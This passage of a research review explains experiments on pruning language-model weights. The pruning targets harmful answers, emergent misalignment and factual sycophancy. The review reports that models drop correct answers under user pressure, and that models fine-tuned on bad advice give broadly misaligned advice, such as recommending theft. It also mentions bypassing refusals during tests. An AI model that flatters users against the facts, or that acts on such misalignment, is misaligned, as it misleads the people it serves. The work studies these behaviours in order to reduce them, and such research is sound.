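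The researchers chose how many weights to remove and how many to protect by looking for a setting with a harmfulness score below 0.1 on the 100 validation requests and the smallest loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no setting scored below 0.1, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that lost no more than a tenth of the accuracy. They removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

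Most tests used requests from other collections. The main one was HEx-PHI, from which the researchers took 150 requests about adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and violations of privacy. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness to help and for specific, relevant information, so willing but vague or garbled answers scored low. Refusals also scored low, even if the model could still write harmful answers, so in most tests the researchers bypassed the models' refusals.

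### How much harmful ability was left

The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning. The last row uses the 100 validation requests and the best setting that reduced TriviaQA accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.080 → 0.001 | 0.078 → 0.006 | 0.103 → 0.006 |
| Refusals bypassed, first method | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
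| Refusals bypassed, second method | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Refusals bypassed, strongest method | 0.79 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.06 |

Pruning greatly reduced harmfulness in every case except Llama under the second method, where it removed less than half. When the researchers applied that method at a lower strength, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, no better than the original's 0.218.

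The last row also makes pruning look more effective than it is, because the validation requests come from the same collection as the pruning set. On the HEx-PHI requests, the strongest method still produced average scores of 0.35 in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen 14B and 0.46 in Qwen 32B after pruning. The unpruned Llama scored 0.67, so by this measure pruning removed only about half of its harmful ability. These tiny sets of weights clearly matter a lot, but two of the three models could still write many harmful answers without them.

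The pruned models often broke down when they could not refuse. In the paper's examples, Llama repeated fragments of warnings, and Qwen 14B repeated a single letter. Such output is harmless, but a developer would not want it from a safe model. The breakdown was not universal, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of Llama's answers to harmful requests fell only from 0.72 to 0.69, while Qwen 14B's fell from 0.96 to 0.75.

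General damage probably doesn't explain most of the reduction, since the random control described earlier had almost no effect. The other control removed the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones. This worked nearly as well in an easier test, but left considerably more harmful ability under the strongest bypass. Using only the easier test would have missed most of this difference.

### What the models lost

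Two of the models had these general scores before and after pruning:

| | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average accuracy on other language tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

A loss of four or five points is modest given such a large drop in harmfulness, though a company would notice it in a commercial model. The pruned models also followed instructions less well.

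Standard benchmarks contain few questions that resemble harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about finance. They chose this topic because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and pruning might also affect how models answer similar but legitimate questions.

Pruning changed how the models responded to harmless questions. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% afterwards, while the share that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but they began to apologise before answering, in 73.0% of cases for the 14B model and 45.9% for the 32B model. Neither had apologised before pruning. Their answers also became slightly less coherent.

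For Llama, this loss is more serious than any in the benchmark table. A preservation set of general instructions evidently did not protect the model's answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Adding such questions to the set might help, but the researchers did not test this.

### Whether different harms share weights

Orgad and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. If so, removing the weights behind malware would leave the model still able to produce hate speech. They scored weights using examples from one category of harm, pruned the model based on those scores, and tested it on another category. Some requests belong to two categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, so the researchers excluded any pruning example that also belonged to the test category. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 examples remained, because smaller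 pruning sets often damaged the model.

Pruning on one category substantially reduced harmfulness in the others, in all three models. The selected weights also overlapped. The researchers measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*:

J(A, B) = (number of weights in both sets) / (number of weights in either set)

Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 500 have an index of 500/1,500, or about 0.33. The index was consistently higher between the sets for two categories of harm than between the set for a category of harm and a set selected on TriviaQA answers.

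The transfer is stronger evidence than the overlap because some of the shared weights could reflect the length and format of the answers. Harmful answers tend to be long, and many are lists of steps, while trivia answers are short. The preservation set reduces this problem because it includes ordinary instructions, which also call for long answers and lists. Weights selected on harmless step-by-step instructions would have made a better comparison than weights selected on trivia.

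The shared weights are spread across more than one part of the model. Orgad and colleagues removed the selected weights from only a continuous run of layers, to see whether a short run could reproduce the full effect. In Llama, half the layers were enough, with a harmfulness score of 0.32 under the strongest bypass. Pruning the best quarter left the score at 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the Qwen models, even pruning the best half had a much weaker effect than pruning all the layers. Pruning fewer layers also removes fewer weights, so the test does not fully separate the effect of where the weights are from the effect of how many are removed. The results still make it unlikely that harmful answers depend on a single step that could be removed at one point in the model.

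### The same method applied to facts

B-TAP might isolate any ability this well. To check, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions as the pruning set. The experiment also tests the earlier prediction that facts should be harder to isolate than a style.

Attempts to remove TriviaQA ability without affecting harmful answers failed in all three models. As accuracy on TriviaQA fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. When pruning targeted harmfulness instead, harmfulness dropped steeply while TriviaQA accuracy barely changed. This difference suggests that the method alone does not explain why harmful answers can be removed separately.

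However, this control is less conclusive because its second ability, giving harmful answers, depends on facts. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers with specific information, so a model that has lost many facts should get a lower harmfulness score even if pruning has damaged nothing else. The dependence runs only one way, since answering trivia does not require a willingness to do harm. A fairer control would check whether removing facts also damages abilities that need little factual knowledge, such as grammar or answering questions about a supplied text. The result supports the prediction about facts and styles, but it cannot show that factual knowledge is inseparable from everything else.

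### Writing harmful answers and recognising them

A model that moderates online content must recognise threats and fraud, so removing all its knowledge of harm would make it less useful. Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. They bypassed refusals here too, and the last two rows of the table show why.

| | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
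| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refused to say whether a request was harmful | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |
| Refused to explain why it was harmful | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

The pruned models kept most of their ability to detect and explain harm, but their harmfulness scores on the same kind of requests fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to zero in Qwen 14B. Writing harmful answers and understanding them therefore depend on partly different weights. Further training can restore some of the ability to write such answers, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge remains.

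Pruning did impair recognition, though. Llama's false alarms rose from 2% to 32%, and averaging over harmful and harmless requests partly hides this increase. In normal use, both pruned models also refused almost every request for an explanation. They would be poor content moderators as they stand, even though they retain much of the necessary ability.

The researchers also tried pruning the other abilities. After they removed the detection weights from Qwen 14B, it classified almost no harmful requests as harmful, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But its average on the other language tests fell from 66% to 51%, so the removal was less selective than it appears from TriviaQA alone. In Llama, detection, factual accuracy and coherence all declined together, and the researchers found no setting that removed detection alone. Whether an ability can be removed separately therefore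 depends on the model as well as the ability.

The sets of weights for writing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm overlapped little, with every Jaccard index below 0.033. Two sets of 1,000 weights with an index of 0.033 would share about 64. The overlap is still far more than chance would produce at such low sparsity, and pruning one ability sometimes affected another. Refusal also depends on only about 3% of the weights, according to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), so pruning can weaken a model's safety as well as strengthen it.

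### Why separability grows with alignment training

*Alignment training* teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues suspected that it also makes harmful answers easier to separate from other abilities. They compared chat models with the *pretrained* models they came from, which learned to predict text but had little or no training as assistants. For each model, they tried many sparsities and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that kept the loss of TriviaQA accuracy within a fixed limit.

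With a limit of five points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47.5% in the pretrained version. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 65.5% and 18.3%. The Qwen models fit this pattern less well, because pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 93% in the pretrained 14B and 32B versions, only slightly less than in the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues point out that these pretrained models already refused 40% to 48% of the requests, so their training text probably included examples of refusals.

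OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, allows a closer look because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. After three stages of pretraining, the model went through three more:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
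- *Reinforcement learning* (RL) rewards good answers that the model produces itself.

The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved while TriviaQA accuracy fell by no more than ten points. In the stronger test, the researchers removed the refusal mechanism from the pruned models before measuring harmfulness. They ran this test only on the assistant versions.

| Stage | Harmfulness reduction, weaker bypass | Harmfulness reduction, stronger bypass |
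|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | – |
| Long-text training | 77.6% | – |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After RL | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning looked effective in the weaker test, but most of the effect disappeared in the stronger test, where the model could not refuse. Pruning had mainly made the model refuse more often, raising the rate of refusals and warnings from 46% to 96%. After DPO, pruning reduced the model's ability to write harmful answers even when it could not refuse. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the SFT model in the stronger test, with a reduction of 39.7%.

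Ten points is a generous allowance for OLMo, whose accuracy before pruning was between 33% and 45%. With an allowance of five points, the reductions in the stronger test were 38.5% after SFT, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after RL. Separability still jumps between SFT and DPO, but it no longer rises at every stage.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first adds a refusal mechanism and later reorganises the weights behind harmful answers, but they caution that they cannot tell whether DPO causes the second change. Each later version of the model has had more training in total, on different data and for different goals, so the effects of alignment are confounded with those of further training. Training two copies of the SFT model further for the same length of time, with safety examples in only one, would separate these effects.

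Model size may also affect how well pruning works. Among the Qwen chat models, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion weights. It could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of general ability, and it worked best at 14 and 32 billion. These results come from the weaker bypass. Under the strongest one, Qwen 32B kept more harmful ability than Qwen 14B on the HEx-PHI requests. Orgad and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between models because they did not search for the best settings for each.

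### A score that needs no gradients

B-TAP needs gradients, which take much more memory to compute than simply running a model. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, avoided them by adapting Wanda's score. They measured the inputs only while the model was processing its response, and compared unsafe responses with safe ones:

I_ij = |w_ij| · a_j(unsafe) / (|w_ij| · a_j(safe) + ε)

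Here a_j is the size of input *j* over the response, and ε again prevents division by zero. (The formula in the paper uses the size of all the inputs together, which would give nearly every weight in a matrix the same score, so Si and colleagues presumably measured each input separately, as Wanda does.)

The weight's magnitude appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels, leaving a_j(unsafe)/a_j(safe). Weights that receive the same input therefore get nearly the same score. In effect, the method ranks neurons by how much more active they are in unsafe responses than in safe ones, much as Pochinkov and Schoots did with code and general text. Like their ratio, the score ignores the direction of a weight's effect.

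The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the model's own responses to a variety of prompts, label them safe or unsafe with an automatic classifier, and choose 32 varied examples of each.
2. Score the weights in every matrix and find the matrix whose top-scoring weights stand out most.
3. Remove the top 10% of the weights in that matrix.
4. Recalculate the scores and repeat until about 3% of the model's weights are gone, then choose the best version produced along the way.

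A *greedy* search always prunes the top-ranked matrix. A *beam* search follows five promising sequences of removals at once and compares the resulting models by how well they still predict safe responses and how badly they predict unsafe ones. In the chosen version of Mistral-7B, the search had pruned 27 matrices, all attention output matrices or the second matrix of an MLP. Pruning 10% of each comes to about 1% of the model, more than a thousand times the share that B-TAP removed.

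The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The third column covers harmless requests that sound harmful, and the quality score is out of ten.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
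| Pruning in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam pruning | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

(Circuit breaking is a kind of fine-tuning that redirects unsafe answers into random text.)

Choosing matrices one at a time clearly mattered, since removing 3% evenly in one pass ruined the answers and left many of them unsafe. Quality fell by almost a point and refusals of harmless requests doubled, so it is hard to accept Si and colleagues' description of the loss of general performance as negligible. Pruning compares more favourably with the other safety methods, since circuit breaking and safety instructions eliminated unsafe answers but led to even more refusals of harmless requests.

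Beam pruning also reduced the share of unsafe answers in larger Mistral models, from 24.2% to 4.3% at 12 billion weights and from 15.8% to 3.8% at 23 billion. In LLaVA, a model that also accepts images, the share fell from 17.1% to 2.0%, but quality dropped from 7.88 to 6.45. Three models from other families also gave fewer unsafe answers. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 42.5% to 65.0% in one of them, Gemma-7B, but fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama 3.

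The true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher than these figures, because the classifier misses about three in ten unsafe answers (its reported recall is 69%). This matters less when comparing methods, unless pruning changes the kind of unsafe answer that the classifier misses.

On Mistral-7B, the greedy search took 455 seconds and used 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,200 seconds and 36 gigabytes for circuit breaking. The beam search needed the same memory but took 2,457 seconds, about twice as long as circuit breaking. On the 23-billion-weight model it took more than four and a half hours. The pruned models run at the same speed as before, whereas the safety instructions add 775 tokens to every prompt.

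Much of the improvement comes from more refusals. On the main set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Four kinds of attack designed to defeat refusals succeeded 46% to 54% of the time before pruning and 1% to 22% afterwards. The protection therefore holds up fairly well under attack. Unlike Orgad and colleagues, however, Si and colleagues did not disable refusals altogether, so we cannot tell from their results how far the model lost the ability to write harmful answers. They also did not compare their method with removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same matrices.

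### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, because some questions bring out much more bad behaviour than others. In one of Orgad and colleagues' examples, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice recommended stealing from one's husband when asked about an unhappy marriage.

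Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could prevent this spread. They used three datasets of harmful advice, about medicine, extreme sports and finance, and the same three chat models as before. For each dataset, the experiment went as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 examples as the pruning set.
2. Use B-TAP to find and remove the weights in the original chat model that most favour these bad answers.
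3. Fine-tune the pruned model on the other 5,000 examples.
4. Ask it eight open-ended questions, each in two formats, and have another language model judge the answers.

The pruning happens before the model learns the bad behaviour. This is possible because computing the score requires only the gradient on a given answer, even if the model is unlikely to write that answer itself.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. The last condition matters because one of the eight questions is about how to make money quickly, and a model trained on risky financial advice can be expected to answer it badly even if its misalignment has not spread to other subjects.

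Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while removing random weights of similar size did not. Pruning weights selected with one dataset often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. The selected sets also overlapped more with one another than with weights for trivia. In the marriage example, the pruned model suggested therapy and time apart.

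The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. After fine-tuning, their advice on the examples used for pruning was about as bad as that of the unpruned models. So pruning did not simply make the models unable to learn from the data. Plausibly, fine-tuning can fit the bad advice in more than one way, and pruning blocks a way that also affects other subjects.

The results for a single dataset may be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the pruning settings that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on that dataset. The transfer between datasets is better evidence of a shared mechanism. Pruning usually reduced general ability only slightly, but Qwen 14B became significantly worse at coding after losing the weights selected with the extreme-sports examples.

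The weights whose removal reduces emergent misalignment mostly differ from those behind answers to harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* that the concentration of harmful abilities in a few weights "explains emergent misalignment". They also described the weights removed in the narrow-domain experiment as harm-generation weights. For the revised version, they pruned models using answers to harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on the three advice datasets. This pruning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning with the advice datasets did. The revised paper treats harmful responses and emergent misalignment as distinct problems, so a model that has lost much of its ability to help with harmful requests may still become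 broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad data.

Experiments on a model's internal signals also point to a mechanism that exists before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal signals on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which removed a *subspace* (a set of directions in those signals) at every step of fine-tuning without deleting any weights. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% without the intervention, 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed, and zero when the chosen subspace was removed.

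The experimenters also added the subspace to the signals of a model that had not been fine-tuned, and this alone made it broadly misaligned. Pruning cannot provide this kind of evidence because it shows only the effect of removing something. The location of the intervention also mattered, since misalignment developed as usual when they removed the same subspace from the weight gradients instead of the signals.

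## Removing sycophancy, and the useful updating lost with it

*Factual sycophancy* means giving up a correct answer because the user, without offering evidence, doubts it or prefers another. In one example from Shapira and colleagues, a boat on a river that flows north is travelling northeast, and the correct answer is that the wind is pushing it east. The user replies that this just doesn't look right, and a sycophantic model picks another direction.

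A model could avoid sycophancy by never changing its answers, but then it would also ignore a textbook that contradicted it. Pruning therefore has to weaken the model's tendency to change answers to please the user, while preserving its tendency to change them in response to evidence. This is probably harder than separating harmful answers from general ability, because the behaviour to remove closely resembles the behaviour to keep. In both, the model reads a claim in the prompt and revises its answer.

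### How often the pruned models gave way

Shapira and colleagues used B-TAP, the scoring method described earlier, to remove 1,000 weights from the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They selected the weights using questions about common sense and school science, with added remarks from a user who endorsed a wrong option or doubted the right one.

They tested the pruned models on new questions, with reworded remarks and new kinds of pressure. The table shows the share of questions on which each model gave way, before and after pruning. The third row uses OpenBookQA, a dataset that was not used to choose the weights.

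| Kind of pressure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original wordings | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| More natural wordings | 54.2% → 35.7% | 53.5% → 31.6% |
| Original wordings, new dataset | 58.9% → 39.0% | 52.4% → 31.7% |
| User wants a certain answer to be right | 57.7% → 38.7% | 73.6% → 36.0% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| User gives a reason | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |

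The random control described earlier changed almost nothing, so the choice of weights mattered. The effect also carried over to wordings and questions that the method had never used. The pushback test was slightly easier than it looks, because the pruning set already contained remarks that followed an answer.

The pruned models were still quite sycophantic. Llama deferred to the user on more than a third of the questions in every row, and on more than half when the user gave a reason. These reasons had no substance. For instance, one user states that the wording rules out the other choices but doesn't explain how. Such a remark has the form of an argument, which may be why both models deferred to it so often.

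### Prompts and steering as alternatives

A developer can also simply tell a model not to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. In the reflective prompt, they ask the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. In the assertive prompt, which is longer, they tell the model not to change its answer just because the user pushes back.

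They also tried *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs, but not its weights. They measured how a wrong suggestion shifted the signals at the end of the prompt, averaged this shift over many questions, and added a multiple of the average to the signals in one layer. They used a separate set of questions to choose the layer and the size and sign of the multiple.

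The first three columns of results show how often the models gave way on new questions from the two original datasets, and the last two show accuracy on general tests.

| Model and method | Original wordings | Pushback | Reasons | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama* | | | | | |
| None | 57.4% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Pruning | 37.5% | 48.6% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 61.6% |
| Reflective prompt | 21.8% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
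| Assertive prompt | 43.2% | 46.7% | 89.5% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Steering | 55.0% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 45.0% | 21.6% |
| *Qwen* | | | | | |
| None | 51.3% | 38.1% | 72.1% | 67.9% | 39.6% |
| Pruning | 29.4% | 14.8% | 45.5% | 64.3% | 40.2% |
| Reflective prompt | 48.3% | 31.9% | 70.1% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Assertive prompt | 43.6% | 35.7% | 75.0% | 52.4% | 20.4% |
| Steering | 50.3% | 33.3% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 36.2% |

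In Llama, the reflective prompt reduced sycophancy much more than pruning did, except when the user gave a reason. It worked best when users merely wanted an answer to be right, cutting the sycophancy rate from 57.7% to 4.3%. But it also lowered accuracy by 21 points on MMLU and 25 points on TriviaQA.

A prompt cannot delete knowledge, so these drops need another explanation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama's accuracy with the same prompt was 47.5%, slightly above the original 46.4%. Perhaps the prompt made the model hedge or answer in a form that some tests' grading did not accept. If so, a better prompt might avoid much of these drops, and the MMLU figures overstate pruning's advantage over prompting.

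Pruning has a clearer advantage in Qwen, where the reflective prompt barely helped and still lowered MMLU accuracy by ten points. Pruning lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.6 points and the score on one set of programming problems by 3.7. These were pruning's largest losses in either model across 12 general tests.

Steering did little against sycophancy and badly damaged Llama's recall of facts. But this was a simple version of steering, applied at a single position in the text. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. The tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but steering can do better than the weak result in the table.

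### Corrections that the pruned models resisted

Because none of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an outside source, Shapira and colleagues could use such sources to check for a side effect. They attributed claims to a textbook, an expert, a lookup tool or a source that is right 90% of the time. Some claims were false, and others corrected a mistake the model had made. The pruned models followed both kinds less often.

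The researchers also measured how far each claim moved the model, even when its final answer stayed the same. If *p* is the probability of an answer, its log-odds are

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and the effect of a claim that endorses an answer is

logit(p with the claim) − logit(p without it)

For a claim that only doubts an answer, the effect is the fall in that answer's log-odds. These are the average effects before and after pruning, with the remark in the same message as the question:

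| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 → 1.57 | 17.20 → 11.29 |

As an example of the third row, suppose Llama gives a correct answer a probability of only 1%. A shift of 6.14 raises this to about 82%, so the model accepts the correction, while a shift of 2.86 raises it to about 15%, so the model probably keeps its wrong answer.

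In Llama, the effect of a reliable source endorsing the right answer fell by 53%, while the effect of a user endorsing a wrong one fell by 35%. Pruning thus weakened a useful behaviour more than the one it targeted. Qwen did better, with falls of 25% and 42%. (The rows use different questions, because a correction requires an initial mistake, so the comparison is rough.)

The pruned models still used information in their prompts. In another test, they sorted film reviews and news articles into categories with made-up names such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings they could learn only from examples in the prompt. Llama's accuracy changed from 90% to 88% on reviews and from 42% to 43% on news, and Qwen's rose on both. With 100 items in each test, these differences are small enough to be chance. Pruning seems to have damaged only the models' use of claims about what the answer is.

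### Why one set of weights might serve both

Shapira and colleagues think factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful behaviour they call *in-context updating*, which means revising an answer in light of new information in the prompt. On this view, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. The usual explanation is instead that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval.

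Their experiments on four commercial models partly support the first view. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Models followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see their reply. Models that resisted users also tended to resist reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

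If the two behaviours share a mechanism, B-TAP should find some of the same weights for both. Shapira and colleagues ran the selection again with 512 examples in which the model followed a reliable source and no user expressed an opinion. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeated selections for sycophancy share only about 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so this overlap is a little under half of what a perfect match would give. Weights selected for plain factual recall hardly overlapped with those for sycophancy.

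Both sets of prompts contain an extra sentence that endorses or rejects an option, and the recall questions do not, so some shared weights may just help the model read such a sentence. A control with sentences that mention an option without taking a position on it would help settle this.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a few attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model produces its answer. Switching off a small number of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion, but the experiment did not test whether the model still accepted good corrections. Seven of the ten most important heads were also among the top ten in the pretrained model, where they had less than half the effect, so chat training seems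 to strengthen an existing mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also found that a user's doubt and a user's wrong suggestion affect the model largely through different attention heads, with only four of the top ten in common. This may explain why pruning Llama reduced the effect of a wrong suggestion by 35% but the effect of doubt by only 11%. If the examples used to choose which weights to prune mix the two, the choice may favour weights involved in one of them.

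### Praise and social agreement

"Sycophancy" can also mean flattery or excessive agreement about personal matters, and pruning against factual sycophancy did not consistently reduce either. Excessively positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen, averaged over the three subjects. On open-ended personal questions, a combined measure of social agreement fell only from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen.

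That measure comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which reports that models with little factual sycophancy can have high rates of social sycophancy. Different kinds of sycophancy also have different internal signals. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that steering could raise or lower praise with little effect on agreement with false claims, and vice versa.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Their steering directions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (cosine similarity 0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). Pruning against factual sycophancy might therefore affect sycophancy about opinions more in Gemma than it did in Llama.

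### Testing for stubbornness

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on a test that counts only bad changes. Such a test cannot distinguish better judgement from stubbornness, so researchers should pair it with one that counts good changes. The weights behind any behaviour that people describe with a single word may also serve a useful function that the word doesn't cover, and a preservation set of general questions may not protect that useful function.

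The problem also occurs with steering and training. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B away from agreeing with users and found that it also agreed about 20% less often with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Testing only false statements would have missed this. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep correct answers under pressure. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 33 points less often but also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown evidence.

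However, the trade-off is not inevitable. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both goals together, and on one dataset Llama-3.1-8B gave way 47 points less often and accepted 13.5 points more corrections. Joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The equivalent for pruning would be to add examples of accepted corrections to the preservation set, which Shapira and colleagues did not do. This would protect some of the weights that the two behaviours share, but would probably leave more sycophancy in place.

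The required length of the answer may matter as well. In the pruning experiments, the models had to reply with a single letter. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models whether they were sure and varied how much they could write before answering again. If *a* is the share of right answers before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

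(1 − a)c − ak

With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Internal signals that predicted self-correction also predicted abandoning right answers, but only when replies were short.

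Lee's challenges contained no evidence, so these corrections differ from accepting a textbook's answer. But the result raises the possibility that sycophancy and useful updating overlap most when a model can't reason before answering. Letting the pruned models explain themselves before choosing a letter would show whether they recover some of the lost corrections and whether the sycophancy also returns.

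## Whether pruning erases a behaviour or only blocks it

Pruning can erase a behaviour by removing weights that hold information the behaviour needs. It can also leave that information in the remaining weights and only block the model from using it. The resulting models can give identical answers, so ordinary tests do not distinguish them, but they respond differently to further training.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, where a model's internal signals still carry some of the information, but less than before. At the strictest level, which the survey calls true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data.

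### Why the speed of return matters

A model that still has the information only needs to reconnect it, which may take a few examples. A model that has lost it must learn it again. The return of a behaviour proves little by itself, though, because almost any model can learn almost any behaviour with enough training. The useful comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour. If that model needs T_new training steps to learn it and the pruned model needs T_back steps to recover it, then

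savings = 1 − T_back / T_new

If a new model needs 1,000 training steps to learn the behaviour and the pruned model needs 200 to relearn it, the savings (the fraction of steps avoided) are 0.8, and most of what the behaviour requires was still there after pruning. Savings near zero suggest that pruning erased the behaviour.

The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for the same effect in speech recognition models that learned one language and then switched to another. After 4,000 training updates on French, one model's accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about what it scored on shuffled input (25.4%), so by that test it had forgotten German. But models that had switched languages relearned their first language 14%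 faster than models that had never heard it. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model without that history removed a significant part of the advantage, which shows that the original layers held some of the traces of the first language.

For large language models, the ideal comparison, with a model trained without the unwanted data, is rarely possible, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) therefore used models small enough to train twice. They trained one model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone.

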